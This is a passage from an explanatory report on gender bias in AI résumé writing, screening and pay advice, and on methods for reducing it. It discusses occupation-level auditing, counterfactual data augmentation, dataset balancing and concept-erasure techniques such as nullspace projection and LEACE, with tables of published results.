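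The résumés differed by gender before anyone scored them, because the models more often described women as friendly, helpful to colleagues and willing to take on extra duties, qualities that seldom lead to promotion. The researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, then trained a classifier to tell from the remaining text whether a model had written the résumé for a woman or a man. The classifier was right 81% of the time, close to what Leininger and colleagues found for German résumés, so deleting the names would again have done little to hide gender.

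The scores and salaries differed as follows:

| What the researchers measured | Occupations | Result for women compared with men |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability score | At most 10% women | About 2.7% lower |
| Suitability score | More than 80% women | Higher by about the same amount |
| Suitability score | All 98 | Almost no difference |
| Passing a simulated first screening | Less than 10% women | 4.8 percentage points less likely |
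| Recommended pay, with gender stated | All 98 | 1.6% lower, or about $79 a month on $5,000 |
| Recommended pay, with gender stated | Those with especially large pay gaps | Up to about $186 a month lower |

The average score looks fair only because the penalty for women in some jobs offsets the penalty for men in others. Each penalty falls on people who apply for work that is unusual for their sex, such as a woman who wants to be an electrician or a man who wants to be a nurse. Employers who relied on such scores would help keep occupations as segregated as they are.

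The gaps in pay, however, do not cancel out, and models suggest lower salaries for women on average. The researchers worry that a woman who asks a chatbot what salary to request may mistake the answer for an objective valuation of her work. She would then ask for less without knowing that the model would have suggested a higher figure to a man.

Part of the gap in scores came from the stated gender and part from the wording. When the researchers changed only the stated gender on a résumé, the models could score it differently. The phrases a model chose when writing the résumé also affected the score. A woman could therefore get a lower score both because a model had described her experience more weakly and because a model then scored the résumé more harshly.

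When the models had detailed facts about an applicant's education and experience, the résumés they wrote for women and men became more alike, but the bias in scoring remained. The change in the résumés makes sense, because a model with few facts has to invent a plausible career, and it is easy to base one on a stereotype.

Instructions did not solve the problem either. Asking the models to be gender-neutral changed very little, and telling them to favour women raised women's scores far too much in every occupation. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, puts the overcorrection at more than 20% of the score, at least seven times the 2.7% penalty in the most male-dominated jobs. In jobs where women already had the advantage, the instruction widened that advantage. Carrasco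 Farré says that in his experience many companies rely on such instructions to correct bias.

There are good reasons to take the results seriously. Elass (2024), in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, registered the plan for the experiments in May 2024, which makes it harder to choose a convenient outcome afterwards. The main outcomes in the plan were differences in the résumés and in screening rates. Pay was not a main outcome, but that December, Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) reported in a seminar abstract that models recommended lower pay for women, and that the effects were strongest in male-dominated or highly unequal occupations. The team has since found both patterns in newer models.

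One conclusion did change. The 2024 abstract reports without qualification that the models discriminate against women when they screen applicants, but the published study finds almost no average difference in scores. The models may have changed between the two versions, or the difference may lie in how the results were summarised.

### How much of the disagreement this explains

Carrasco Farré told SMC España that the new study explains why earlier studies contradicted each other, because the two opposite effects cancel out. If the direction of the bias depends on the job, researchers who test mostly male-dominated jobs will find a bias against women, and those who test mostly female-dominated jobs will find one against men.

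This explains some of the disagreement. It fits the Mexican results well, and it fits the Indian study, in which most models followed job stereotypes. It also fits the negligible gap Rozado found when models rated CVs one at a time, since his 70 professions would have included jobs of both kinds.

If the gaps had cancelled out, the models would have chosen women about half the time, so cancellation does not explain why all 22 of Rozado's models preferred women when they had to choose. A set of mostly female-dominated professions could have tilted the average, but the preference shrank when the models rated candidates one at a time for the same professions. This suggests that the preference came from the form of the question.

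The results of An and colleagues fit even less well. Their models scored résumés one at a time, as in the Bocconi study, yet favoured women across the various jobs tested. Those jobs were all entry-level and the models were older. Either might explain the difference, but nobody seems to have tested this by running the old models through the new experiment.

The choice of model also matters. In the Indian study, six models answered the same question about the same advertisements, and their rates of recommending women ranged from almost zero to nearly 90%. The Bocconi researchers found a smaller difference between models when they replaced the stated gender with a man's or woman's name. Antipov reports that in occupations with large pay gaps, five of the six models still recommended lower pay for women, but GPT 5.4 recommended higher pay for them.

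Language models tend to favour whichever sex already dominates an occupation. Some also have a general preference for one sex, which shows up most clearly when they have to choose between two people. The evidence supports this account better than the broader claims that language models favour women or that they favour men.

### From experiments to real hiring

None of these studies followed real applicants to see who got a job. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) stresses that the Bocconi experiments did not measure lost wages or the number of people turned down, and covered only English and the American labour market. VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, which summarises the work by An and colleagues, suggests that the biases could affect the job prospects of hundreds of thousands of workers. That may be right, but it depends on how many employers use these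 models and how closely they follow the scores, and the experiment measured neither.

Companies also usually don't disclose which models they use, Rochana Chaturvedi told The Register. An employer may not know which model its supplier has chosen. The models differ so much that a result for Ministral is almost useless for judging an employer whose software runs on Claude.

Even when a test uses the same model as an employer, the model may behave differently in real hiring. An employer's instructions might describe the company, its culture and how selective it wants to be, and Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that adding such realistic details to hiring prompts could bring out biases that simpler prompts had not. Applicants may also edit what a chatbot writes for them, and recruiters may overrule a model's score. Recruiters have their own biases, which could offset the model's or add to them,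 so the bias of the whole process can't be worked out from the model alone.

Results also depend on how the test indicates gender. The pay gaps in the table come from prompts that state the applicant's gender, as someone might when asking a chatbot for advice. An employer is more likely to see only a name. GPT 5.4's bias reversed when names replaced the stated gender, so a result from one situation may not hold in the other.

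Averages across occupations also usually count every occupation equally, even though applicants are spread very unevenly among them. Few women apply to be electricians, so a penalty against women there affects few women in total, but it affects nearly all the women who might make the occupation less male. If an employer hires only electricians, it is irrelevant that the same model favours women in nursing.

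The experiments show that gender itself affects the models' scores. That is enough reason for an employer to test its own system before relying on it, even though the size of the gap may differ there.

### Correcting an average

Debiasing usually begins with a measurement, and these results show how the wrong measurement can lead to a useless or harmful fix. Suppose a model scores women 3 points lower than equally qualified men for electrician jobs and 3 points higher for nursing jobs. The average gap is zero, so a correction based on the average would leave both biases in place.

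If we add primary teacher, where women are also 3 points ahead, the average gap becomes 1 point in women's favour. Taking 1 point off every woman's score returns the average to zero, but leaves a bias in all three jobs. Women are still 2 points ahead in the other two jobs, and female electricians, who were already at a disadvantage, are now 4 points behind instead of 3.

The problem is milder for pay. Raising every salary recommended for a woman by 1.6% would remove the average gap in the Bocconi study. On a salary of $5,000 a month, though, this would add only about $80, less than half the gap in the occupations where it reached $186. In occupations with below-average gaps, women would get higher recommendations than men.

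Carrasco Farré therefore argues that hiring systems should be audited separately for each occupation, especially in the European Union, whose AI Act classes them as high-risk. He points out that a system that should fail would pass an audit based on averages. The Bocconi researchers likewise recommend checking each stage by occupation, from writing the résumé to the final score.

This takes more data than an overall audit. If the scores for one job typically vary by about 10% around their average, then with 30 men's résumés and 30 women's, chance alone would typically shift the difference between the two averages by about 2.6%. That is about as large as the gap the audit is meant to detect. With 500 of each, the shift falls to about 0.6%. Made-up résumés are cheap to produce, so testing this many is realistic for an employer with a few kinds of job, though less so for one with hundreds.

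Even within a single occupation, an audit that compares only the average scores of men and women can miss a gap among men. An and colleagues found that women scored higher than men overall, but Black men scored lower than white men. An employer that corrected only the gender gap, by lowering every woman's score or raising every man's by the same amount, would still leave Black men behind white men with the same qualifications.

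## Can the bias be removed by changing the training data?

Most of a model's bias comes from its training data, so changing that data, unlike correcting the model's average scores, can change what the model learns. Researchers have tried editing text so that it mentions women and men in the same ways, and collecting data that represents people better. Both approaches have greatly reduced particular biases, usually with little loss of accuracy. But they leave many clues to gender in place, and most published tests use small models.

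### Swapping "he" and "she"

The best-known way to edit text is counterfactual data augmentation. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, gave it this name, and Zhao and colleagues developed nearly the same method independently. It has four steps:

1. List pairs of gendered words, such as he/she, father/mother and actor/actress.
2. Copy the training texts, and replace each listed word in the copies with its partner.
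3. Keep the labels the same. If the original label links "the doctor" to "he", the copy links "the doctor" to "she".
4. Train the model on the originals and the copies together.

Swapping the gendered words in "The doctor said he would call his wife" produces "The doctor said she would call her husband". If 80 of 100 sentences about doctors use "he" and 20 use "she", adding a swapped copy of each sentence gives 100 with each pronoun, so the word "doctor" no longer helps a model predict the pronoun.

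Other sentences are harder to swap. "Her" can become either "him" or "his", so a simple program may turn "Her teacher was proud of her" into "His teacher was proud of his". Lu et al. and Zhao et al. use the part of speech of each "her" to choose the right word.

Swapping can also make a true sentence false, as when "Queen Elizabeth" becomes "King Elizabeth". Lu and colleagues therefore leave gendered words alone when they refer to someone with a name. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) point out in *It's All in the Name* that this exception can strengthen the bias. If a text calls Tom a powerful executive and refers to him as "he", the copy does too, so "he" is now linked to executives twice as often in the training data. They swap the names as well, using 2,500 pairs of American first names matched by how common and how strongly gendered they are. This keeps the grammar right, but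 swapping a history book still introduces factual errors.

Swapping gendered words also causes problems in sentences about pregnancy, because "She is pregnant" becomes "He is pregnant", and words like "breastfeed" and "uterus" have no male counterpart. *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover* (2023) gives "She needs a gynecologist" as an example of a sentence in which the person's gender matters.

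Even the word list can cause errors. In *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, Tokpo and Calders (2023) ran a popular version of the method on a real biography of a woman named Memory, who had bachelor's and master's degrees in accountancy. The copy read "Memory received his Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". The list that Lu and colleagues used also pairs "governor" with "matron", and "manager" with "manageress", which treats "manager" as a male word. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) notes that lists work even less well in languages where other words must agree with a person's gender.

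### What training on swapped text achieved

Zhao and colleagues tested swapping on the coreference program that had done badly on WinoBias. In its training documents, over 80% of the people referred to by a gendered pronoun were male, and mentions of men were more than twice as likely to include a job title. They first replaced all names with codes such as "E1", so that "John went to his house" could become "E1 went to her house". Then they added the swapped copies to the training data, and finally replaced the program's word vectors with debiased ones.

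The table shows the program's scores out of 100 on the half of WinoBias used for development. Grammar alone is enough to solve the easier sentences.

| Training | Harder, fits stereotype | Harder, goes against it | Easier, fits stereotype | Easier, goes against it | Ordinary documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.0 | 49.4 | 88.7 | 75.2 | 67.7 |
| Names replaced by codes | 73.5 | 51.2 | 86.3 | 70.3 | 66.4 |
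| Codes and swapped copies | 65.1 | 59.2 | 86.5 | 83.7 | 66.2 |
| Codes, copies and debiased vectors | 63.9 | 62.8 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 66.3 |

On the other half of WinoBias, the full treatment cut the gap from 27.2 points to 2.1 on the harder sentences and from 11.3 to 0.4 on the easier ones. The score on ordinary documents fell only from 67.2 to 66.5, and judging by the table, most of this loss seems to have come from removing the names.

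On the harder sentences, the program with codes and copies made about as many mistakes as before, but they were spread more evenly. Its score rose by about 10 points when the answer went against the stereotype and fell by about 11 when the answer fitted it, as one would expect if the program had been relying on the stereotype to get many of the stereotyped sentences right. It improved overall on the easier sentences because it could use the grammar instead of the stereotype.

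Lu and colleagues put occupations into sentences such as "The [occupation] ran because he was late", and measured bias by how much a program's internal scores changed when "he" became "she". Training on text with gendered words swapped cut the average difference by 66% in one coreference program and 68% in another, and changed their accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The test favoured this method because it swapped the same kinds of words as the training had.

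For a small language model, swapping every listed word cut the bias by 85%, but swapping with exceptions for names cut it by only 46%. The exceptions are meant to keep the text factually correct, and they seem to preserve some of the bias too. Combining fixes can overcorrect. When Lu and colleagues added swapped text and also debiased one program's word vectors both before and after training, the program ended up almost as biased as it started, but in favour of women.

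The results also depend on the text. Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained word vectors on news articles and on Wikipedia, and used WEAT to measure how strongly the vectors linked men with mathematics and women with the arts. Basic swapping reduced the effect size from 1.32 to 0.67 for the news articles, but only from 1.64 to 1.58 for Wikipedia. Their own version, which also swaps names, brought it to −0.19 for the news articles and 1.05 for Wikipedia. This version replaces about half the documents with swapped versions instead of adding copies, so the training data don't grow.

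### Collecting better pictures of faces

With photographs, the usual problem is that the data contain too few pictures of some groups of people, which word lists can't fix. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Two common test sets were mostly pictures of lighter-skinned people (80% and 86%), so the researchers made their own from pictures of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries.

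Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing*, after all three companies had released new versions. The table gives the percentage of people whose gender the programs got wrong.

| Company | Lighter-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned women, second audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
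| IBM | 0.3 | 7.1 | 12.0 | 34.7 | 17.0 |
| Face++ | 0.8 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 34.5 | 4.1 |

The second audit also covered Amazon and Kairos. Amazon's program misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, so the three companies in the first audit may have improved because it embarrassed them. Better data probably helped, but the audits can't show how much. Microsoft said it had expanded its training data and also improved the classifier.

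Official tests later found gender gaps in a related technology. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 programs that judge whether two photographs show the same person. The programs wrongly matched photographs of two different women more often than photographs of two different men, although the differences between races were larger. Many programs had high false match rates for East Asian faces, but several programs developed in China did not. This again suggests that the training data matter, though the institute could not check this without access to the data.

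### Why balanced data can still produce a biased model

Having equal numbers of women and men in the data isn't always enough to remove the bias. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) studied models that recognise objects (using the COCO collection) or activities (using imSitu) in pictures of people. They removed pictures from both collections until each label appeared about equally often with women and with men. This cut COCO from 16,225 pictures of men and 6,601 of women to 3,078 of each.

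To measure how much the labels reveal about gender, they trained a second program to guess a person's gender using only labels such as "plate" or "skis". Then they did the same with the recognition model's output. A model that makes more mistakes should reveal less, so they added random errors to the correct labels until these were only as accurate as the model. Bias amplification is how much more the model's output reveals than these altered labels. In the table, a score of 50% would mean that the program did no better than random guessing.

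| How often the program guessed gender correctly | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the correct labels | 67.7% | 53.2% | 68.3% | 54.0% |
| From labels with random errors | 60.5% | 52.9% | 56.5% | 53.2% |
| From the model's output | 70.5% | 63.2% | 76.9% | 74.8% |
| Amplification, in percentage points | 9.9 | 10.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 |

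Balancing removed almost all the information about gender from the labels but did not reduce the amplification. Wang and colleagues think this is because pictures contain many unlabelled things. For example, women and men may appear equally often in pictures of cooking, but if children also appear in many of these pictures, a model can learn to treat children as a sign of cooking. If children appear with women more often than with men in the collection as a whole, the model will then predict cooking in too many pictures of women. Nobody can balance all such details, and COCO has labels for only 80 kinds of object.

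The explanation is plausible, but the experiment may exaggerate the problem. The second program was given the model's detailed scores but only yes-or-no labels, and detailed scores can carry more information. The balanced collections were also much smaller, which made the models less accurate. On COCO, balancing did reduce how much the output revealed about gender, by about 7 points. Wang and colleagues got a larger reduction in amplification from adversarial debiasing, in which a model is trained to make gender harder for a second model to predict.

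Swapping gendered words has a similar weakness when the labels are biased. The swapped copy of a rejected woman's résumé keeps the label "reject", so a model can no longer learn to mark applicants down for the word "women's", but it can still learn to mark them down for proxies such as "ballet".

### Using a language model to write the copies

Newer methods replace the word list with a language model that rewrites whole passages. *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022) used 98,000 pieces of text rewritten by people to train a model to change details such as a person's gender. It then used that model's rewritten text to train a language model, FairBERTa, from scratch. FairBERTa was fairer than the ordinary version and did just as well on other tasks.

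In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) give already trained models extra training instead. They swap the gendered words in a collection of news commentary, then use Llama 3 8B, a larger model, to rewrite each sentence with more context. They then discard the 30% of rewritten sentences whose meaning is most uncertain to the model they want to debias.

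They tested the method on StereoSet with two older models, BERT and GPT-2. An ideal model has a stereotype score of 50 and scores 100 on the other two measures.

| Extra training | BERT: stereotype | BERT: language | BERT: combined | GPT-2: stereotype | GPT-2: language | GPT-2: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0 | 79.9 | 64.0 | 63.2 | 77.5 | 57.0 |
| Plain swapping | 58.6 | 68.4 | 56.7 | 57.3 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
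| Swapping and rewriting | 57.8 | 78.7 | 66.5 | 56.1 | 75.3 | 66.0 |

Plain swapping made BERT so much worse at language that its combined score fell below the original model's. Rewriting repaired most of this damage but improved the stereotype scores by only about a point more than plain swapping did. When Parihar and colleagues measured bias on three tasks, including Bias in Bios, the two methods did about equally well, except that rewriting helped BERT on one of them. The main benefit of rewriting is therefore that it does less harm to the model's language ability. The largest model they tested has 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is small by today's standards.

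### Training small models from scratch

Extra training comes after a model has learned its stereotypes. To test whether better data can prevent them, researchers have to train a model from the beginning, which takes a lot of computing time. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, reduced that time by using a small model that learns from about 100 million words, roughly as many as a 13-year-old has heard. Training it takes about 30 hours on one graphics processor, compared with over 500 for BERT.

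Adding a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word made the training text 59% longer. The model learned some aspects of language more slowly but nearly caught up, and it ended up clearly less biased. Trhlik and colleagues also trained a second model on the same number of extra sentences, copied at random without swapping. This second model's performance suffered just as much, but its bias fell only a little, so the swapping must have caused most of the reduction in bias.

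In another experiment, they deleted the toxic or hateful sentences, which made up 3.4% of the text. This reduced bias considerably, but deleting the same number of harmless sentences did not. When they had a large language model rewrite the toxic sentences instead, bias fell surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewriting introduced that model's own biases. If so, the method of Parihar and colleagues could have the same problem.

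Trhlik and colleagues argue that small models are a good guide to larger ones. They applied various debiasing methods to BERT and to their small model, and found that the changes in bias and performance in the two models had a correlation of 0.98. But that figure is based on a small number of methods, and the statistical technique finds the combination of measures on which the two models agree best. BERT is also tiny compared with the models behind today's chatbots. The small models are too weak for realistic tasks, so the researchers used only intrinsic measures, which often fail to predict bias on a task. They recommend using small models to find promising methods, then checking those methods on larger models.

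### Why the largest models are hard to test

*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) tested somewhat larger models with less computation by repeating only a short stretch of training. It started from early saved copies of OLMo 2, an open language model, and changed the pronouns in documents that mentioned certain occupations. If the model associated an occupation with men, for example, every "he" in those documents became "she". This reduced the gap on WinoBias in versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. But the repeated stretch was only 500 training steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts. *Pythia* (2023) reports that swapping pronouns during training caused no major drop in accuracy on a word-prediction test.

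Experiments like these repeat part of a model's training with different data. This requires the original training text in its original order, saved copies of the unfinished model, and the exact state of the training program. OLMo's developers publish all of this, so outside researchers can run such experiments on it.

Changing the data late in training may not be enough either. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 780 saved copies of language models and found that bias appeared early and then changed little. The smallest OLMo 2 model acquired most of its bias in the first 7% of its main training. To prevent this bias, a company would probably have to change the data from the start.

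The effect of changing the training data would also be hard to predict. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models trained on different mixtures of text. Leaving out Reddit reduced gender bias on both of their tests, but race bias went up on one and down on the other. A mixture of two collections produced a more stereotyped model (63.5 on StereoSet) than either collection did alone (61.0 and 61.9). They did not test any model with more than 13 billion parameters.

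For the largest models, the amount of text adds to the cost of training. Trhlik and colleagues note that Llama 3 learned from about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). If swapping increased the text by 59%, as it did in their small experiment, the model would have to process almost 9 trillion more tokens. Replacing half the documents, as Hall Maudslay and colleagues do, would avoid the extra text. But to measure the effect properly, a company would still have to train the model twice, once on the original data and once on the changed data.

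## Can gender be erased from a model's internal representations?

Concept erasure edits the numbers that a trained model computes, without retraining it, so that other programs can no longer infer an attribute such as gender from them. The methods have improved a lot since 2016 and can greatly reduce gender gaps in a model's decisions. But the main ones remove only some of the information about gender, and a program that analyzes the numbers in a different way can often still detect it.

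### Removing one direction

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) popularized the idea of erasing gender from a model's internal representations. They studied word vectors of 300 numbers each, trained on Google News articles. In such vectors, the difference between two words often captures how they are related, so "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen". It is also close to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker", which reflects a gender stereotype.

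Their main method has three steps:

1. **Find the gender direction.** Take ten pairs of words, such as she/he, woman/man and Mary/John, and subtract one vector in each pair from the other. The ten differences aren't parallel, partly because words like "man" have other uses ("man the station"). The gender direction, g, is the single direction that accounts for most of the variation among them. It has length 1.
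2. **Neutralise.** Remove the gender direction from every word that should be neutral, such as "nurse", and scale the result back to length 1:

 new w = (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖

 Here w·g measures how far the word lies along the gender direction.
3. **Equalise.** Take a gendered pair such as grandmother/grandfather, average the two vectors and remove the gender direction from the average. Call the result ν. The two words become

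 ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g and ν − √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

The words in each pair then differ only along the gender direction, and neutral words have no component in that direction. "Babysit" is therefore exactly as close to "grandfather" as to "grandmother". Equalising can also destroy useful distinctions, since people "grandfather" a regulation but never "grandmother" one. Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested a softer version, which kept more of the original vectors but removed less of the bias.

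To test the method, they had a program generate 150 analogies of the form "she is to X as he is to Y" and asked ten American crowdworkers to judge each one. At least half the workers found a gender stereotype in 19% of the original analogies, such as "she is to nurse as he is to surgeon". After debiasing, the figure was 6%. The original vectors completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", while the debiased ones gave "physician". Scores on three standard tests of word vectors changed by at most 0.4 points.

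This test favours the method, because the analogies depend on the difference between "she" and "he", which is almost exactly what the method removes from neutral words. Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that bias could also appear between two neutral words. In the original vectors, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to the gender direction. Debiasing moved "receptionist" down the list of occupations closest to "softball", but "bookkeeper" stayed in the top five. They called the results promising but had no way to measure how much of this indirect bias remained.

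### What is left when the direction is gone

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argue from their measurements that removing the gender direction mostly hides the bias, because words that shared a gender stereotype before the removal stay close to each other.

An invented example with three numbers per word shows why. Let the first number be the gender direction, with negative values for female:

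- nurse = (−0.6, 0.8, 0)
- receptionist = (−0.6, 0.64, 0.48)
- captain = (0.6, 0, 0.8)

Neutralising sets the first number to zero and scales each vector back to length 1. The cosines between the words change as follows:

| Pair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse and receptionist | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Nurse and captain | −0.36 | 0.00 |
| Receptionist and captain | 0.02 | 0.60 |

The three words no longer lean towards "he" or "she". But "nurse" is still much closer to "receptionist" than to "captain", because "nurse" and "receptionist" also have similar second numbers. A program that learns to treat "nurse" as a bad sign on a résumé will tend to treat "receptionist" the same way.

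Gonen and Goldberg looked for this pattern in real vectors debiased with either the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues or GN-GloVe. GN-GloVe, a 2018 method by Jieyu Zhao and others, trains new vectors that keep most of the gender information in their last number, so that users can drop that number. Gonen and Goldberg left out words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother", and ranked the rest by how far they lay along the gender direction before debiasing.

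First, they took the 500 most female and 500 most male words and had a program sort them into two groups by similarity, without gender labels. Second, they trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most gendered words and used it to predict the original gender of the other 4,000. Third, they counted how many of each occupation's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male, and compared that count with the occupation's original bias.

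| Test | Bolukbasi method: before | Bolukbasi method: after | GN-GloVe: before | GN-GloVe: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier guesses gender correctly | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation between an occupation's bias and its neighbours' | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

They also repeated three WEAT tests, using first names in place of words like "girl" and "brother", which debiasing handles well. Men's names were still more strongly associated with careers, mathematics and science, and women's with family and the arts. All three associations remained statistically significant after debiasing with either method, though the science result was only just significant with the Bolukbasi method (p = 0.047).

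The first two tests probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary words. The most female words include "bra" and "breastfeeding", and several of the most male ones, such as "rookie" and "training camp", come from sport. Such words would form separate groups in any vectors that captured their meaning. As Bolukbasi and colleagues point out, "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male, but they are also related for reasons other than gender. The test on occupations is more convincing because it covers words that matter in hiring, and most of the correlation remained there too.

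### Removing everything a linear classifier can use

If one direction isn't enough, the obvious reply is to remove more. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let a program find the directions. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, repeats a simple cycle:

1. Train a linear classifier to guess gender from the vectors. Such a classifier only adds up weighted numbers, so it reads gender along a single direction, u.
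2. Remove that direction from every vector: new x = x − (x·u)u, where u has length 1. The classifier is now useless.
3. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

In the invented example, a second round could remove the second number, which is high for "nurse" and "receptionist" and zero for "captain". But a third round would leave nothing. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, so they can lose several dozen directions and still be useful.

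When Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on a set of word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling formerly male words from formerly female ones fell from 100% to 49.3%. The two groups found by Gonen and Goldberg almost disappeared, and the three WEAT associations were no longer significant. Removing ten directions chosen by the program reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 54.4%, compared with 80.7% when the researchers removed ten directions based on word pairs like she/he.

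But the correlation between an occupation's original bias and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. A small neural network, which can combine the numbers in more complicated ways than a linear classifier, still recovered gender 85.0% of the time. Another non-linear classifier, the type Gonen and Goldberg had used, did no better than chance. Whether gender counts as erased therefore depends on the classifier someone uses to look for it.

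Later work found ways to remove less from the word vectors. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared the 35 rounds with a single round that removes the difference between the average male and female vectors. The single round hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and disturbed other relations between words less, but the 35 rounds gave better WEAT scores.

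Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) explained in *LEACE* why one round can be enough. They proved that linear classifiers can learn nothing about gender from a set of vectors if and only if the average vector is the same for women and men. If the averages are equal, any linear score also has the same average for both groups, so training can't improve on giving everyone the same prediction. If the averages differ, a classifier can do better by slightly adjusting its prediction for each vector according to its position along the line between them.

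There are many ways to make two averages equal, and LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least. For two groups, its formula comes to

new x = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where μ is the average of all the vectors, δ is the difference between the women's average and the men's, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. The fraction estimates how far a vector leans towards one group, and the formula takes away that much of δ. Using Σ helps to spare other information that happens to be correlated with gender.

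### What the guarantee leaves out

LEACE's guarantee is exact, but it covers only linear classifiers and the error measures normally used in training, not the percentage of correct answers. Suppose each person is represented by a single number, which is −1 for half the women, 1 for the other half, and 0 for all the men. Both groups average zero, so LEACE would change nothing, and a linear classifier trained in one of the usual ways would learn nothing. But squaring the number separates women from men perfectly. Even a simple cutoff at 0.5 would classify 75% of people correctly if there were as many women as men.

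Other researchers have tried to block non-linear classifiers as well. The method in *Shielded Representations* (2023) resembles nullspace projection but uses a neural network to find what to remove. Belrose and colleagues suspect that it is infeasible to hide an attribute from every possible program without ruining the vectors, unless one knows in detail how the data was produced. They note that, in the worst case, a model could hold the information in a form as hard to decode as encrypted text, and that methods designed to block one kind of non-linear classifier have not worked well against others.

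The guarantee also holds only for the data used to fit the formula. New data will have slightly different averages, so a little gender information can remain.

Both teams tested whether erasure makes decisions fairer, using the biographies in Bias in Bios. The gap in the table is the typical difference in true positive rates between women and men across occupations, so 0.184 means about 18 percentage points.

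| Method and type of input | Accuracy: before | Accuracy: after | Gap: before | Gap: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nullspace projection, word counts | 78.2% | 80.1% | 0.203 | 0.124 |
| Nullspace projection, fastText vectors | 78.1% | 73.0% | 0.184 | 0.089 |
| Nullspace projection, BERT | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |
| LEACE, BERT | 79.3% | 77.3% | 0.198 | 0.084 |
| LEACE, BERT, job classifier retrained afterwards | 79.3% | 78.1% | 0.198 | 0.158 |

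Erasure roughly halved the gap in most cases, and LEACE reduced accuracy on BERT less than nullspace projection did. But when Belrose and colleagues retrained the job classifier on the edited vectors (last row), accuracy rose slightly and most of the gap returned, even though no linear classifier could detect gender in those vectors.

This is possible because equal averages over everyone don't imply equal averages among nurses. Ravfogel and colleagues had noticed the problem, so in each round they trained the gender classifier on people from only one randomly chosen occupation. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) later proved that if gender and a job are associated, a linear method can't hide gender both among people in general and among people with the same job unless it also removes the linear information about the job.

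Suppose 60% of the women in a data set are nurses and 20% of the men are. A fair score for whether someone is a nurse averages 1 for nurses and 0 for everyone else, whatever their sex. The overall average is then 0.6 for women and 0.2 for men, so the score reveals something about gender because it is right about jobs. Erasing gender from the whole data set makes the two averages equal. If the score still separates nurses from others by 1 point within each sex, men must score 0.4 higher on average than women in the same job, so the score now favours men and reveals gender among nurses.

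He and colleagues propose a version of LEACE that removes gender, or any other attribute, only among people with the same correct answer. They tested it on photographs of faces and on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube. On the X-rays, the new version recovered most of the accuracy lost with ordinary LEACE and hid the attribute about equally well within each diagnosis. It may not do as well on résumés, though the proof doesn't depend on the type of data. In hiring, someone therefore has to decide among which people gender should be hidden before choosing a method.

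### Models that act fairly but still encode gender

A model can also behave fairly while its internal representation still contains a lot of information about gender. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, trained a language model, RoBERTa, to predict jobs from the same biographies. They changed the training data in one of three ways: repeating examples until each job had as many women as men, deleting examples to reach the same balance, or deleting names and gendered words. Then they froze all of the model except its last layer, which turns the internal representation into a choice of job, and retrained that layer on the original data.

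They measured how easily another program could extract gender from the internal representation, with a higher score meaning it was easier. They also calculated the gap between women's and men's true positive rates for each job, and measured how that gap correlated with the share of women in the job. The correlation is zero if the model's errors don't follow the stereotype.

| Change to the training data | Ease of extracting gender | Correlation before retraining the last layer | Correlation afterwards |
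|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
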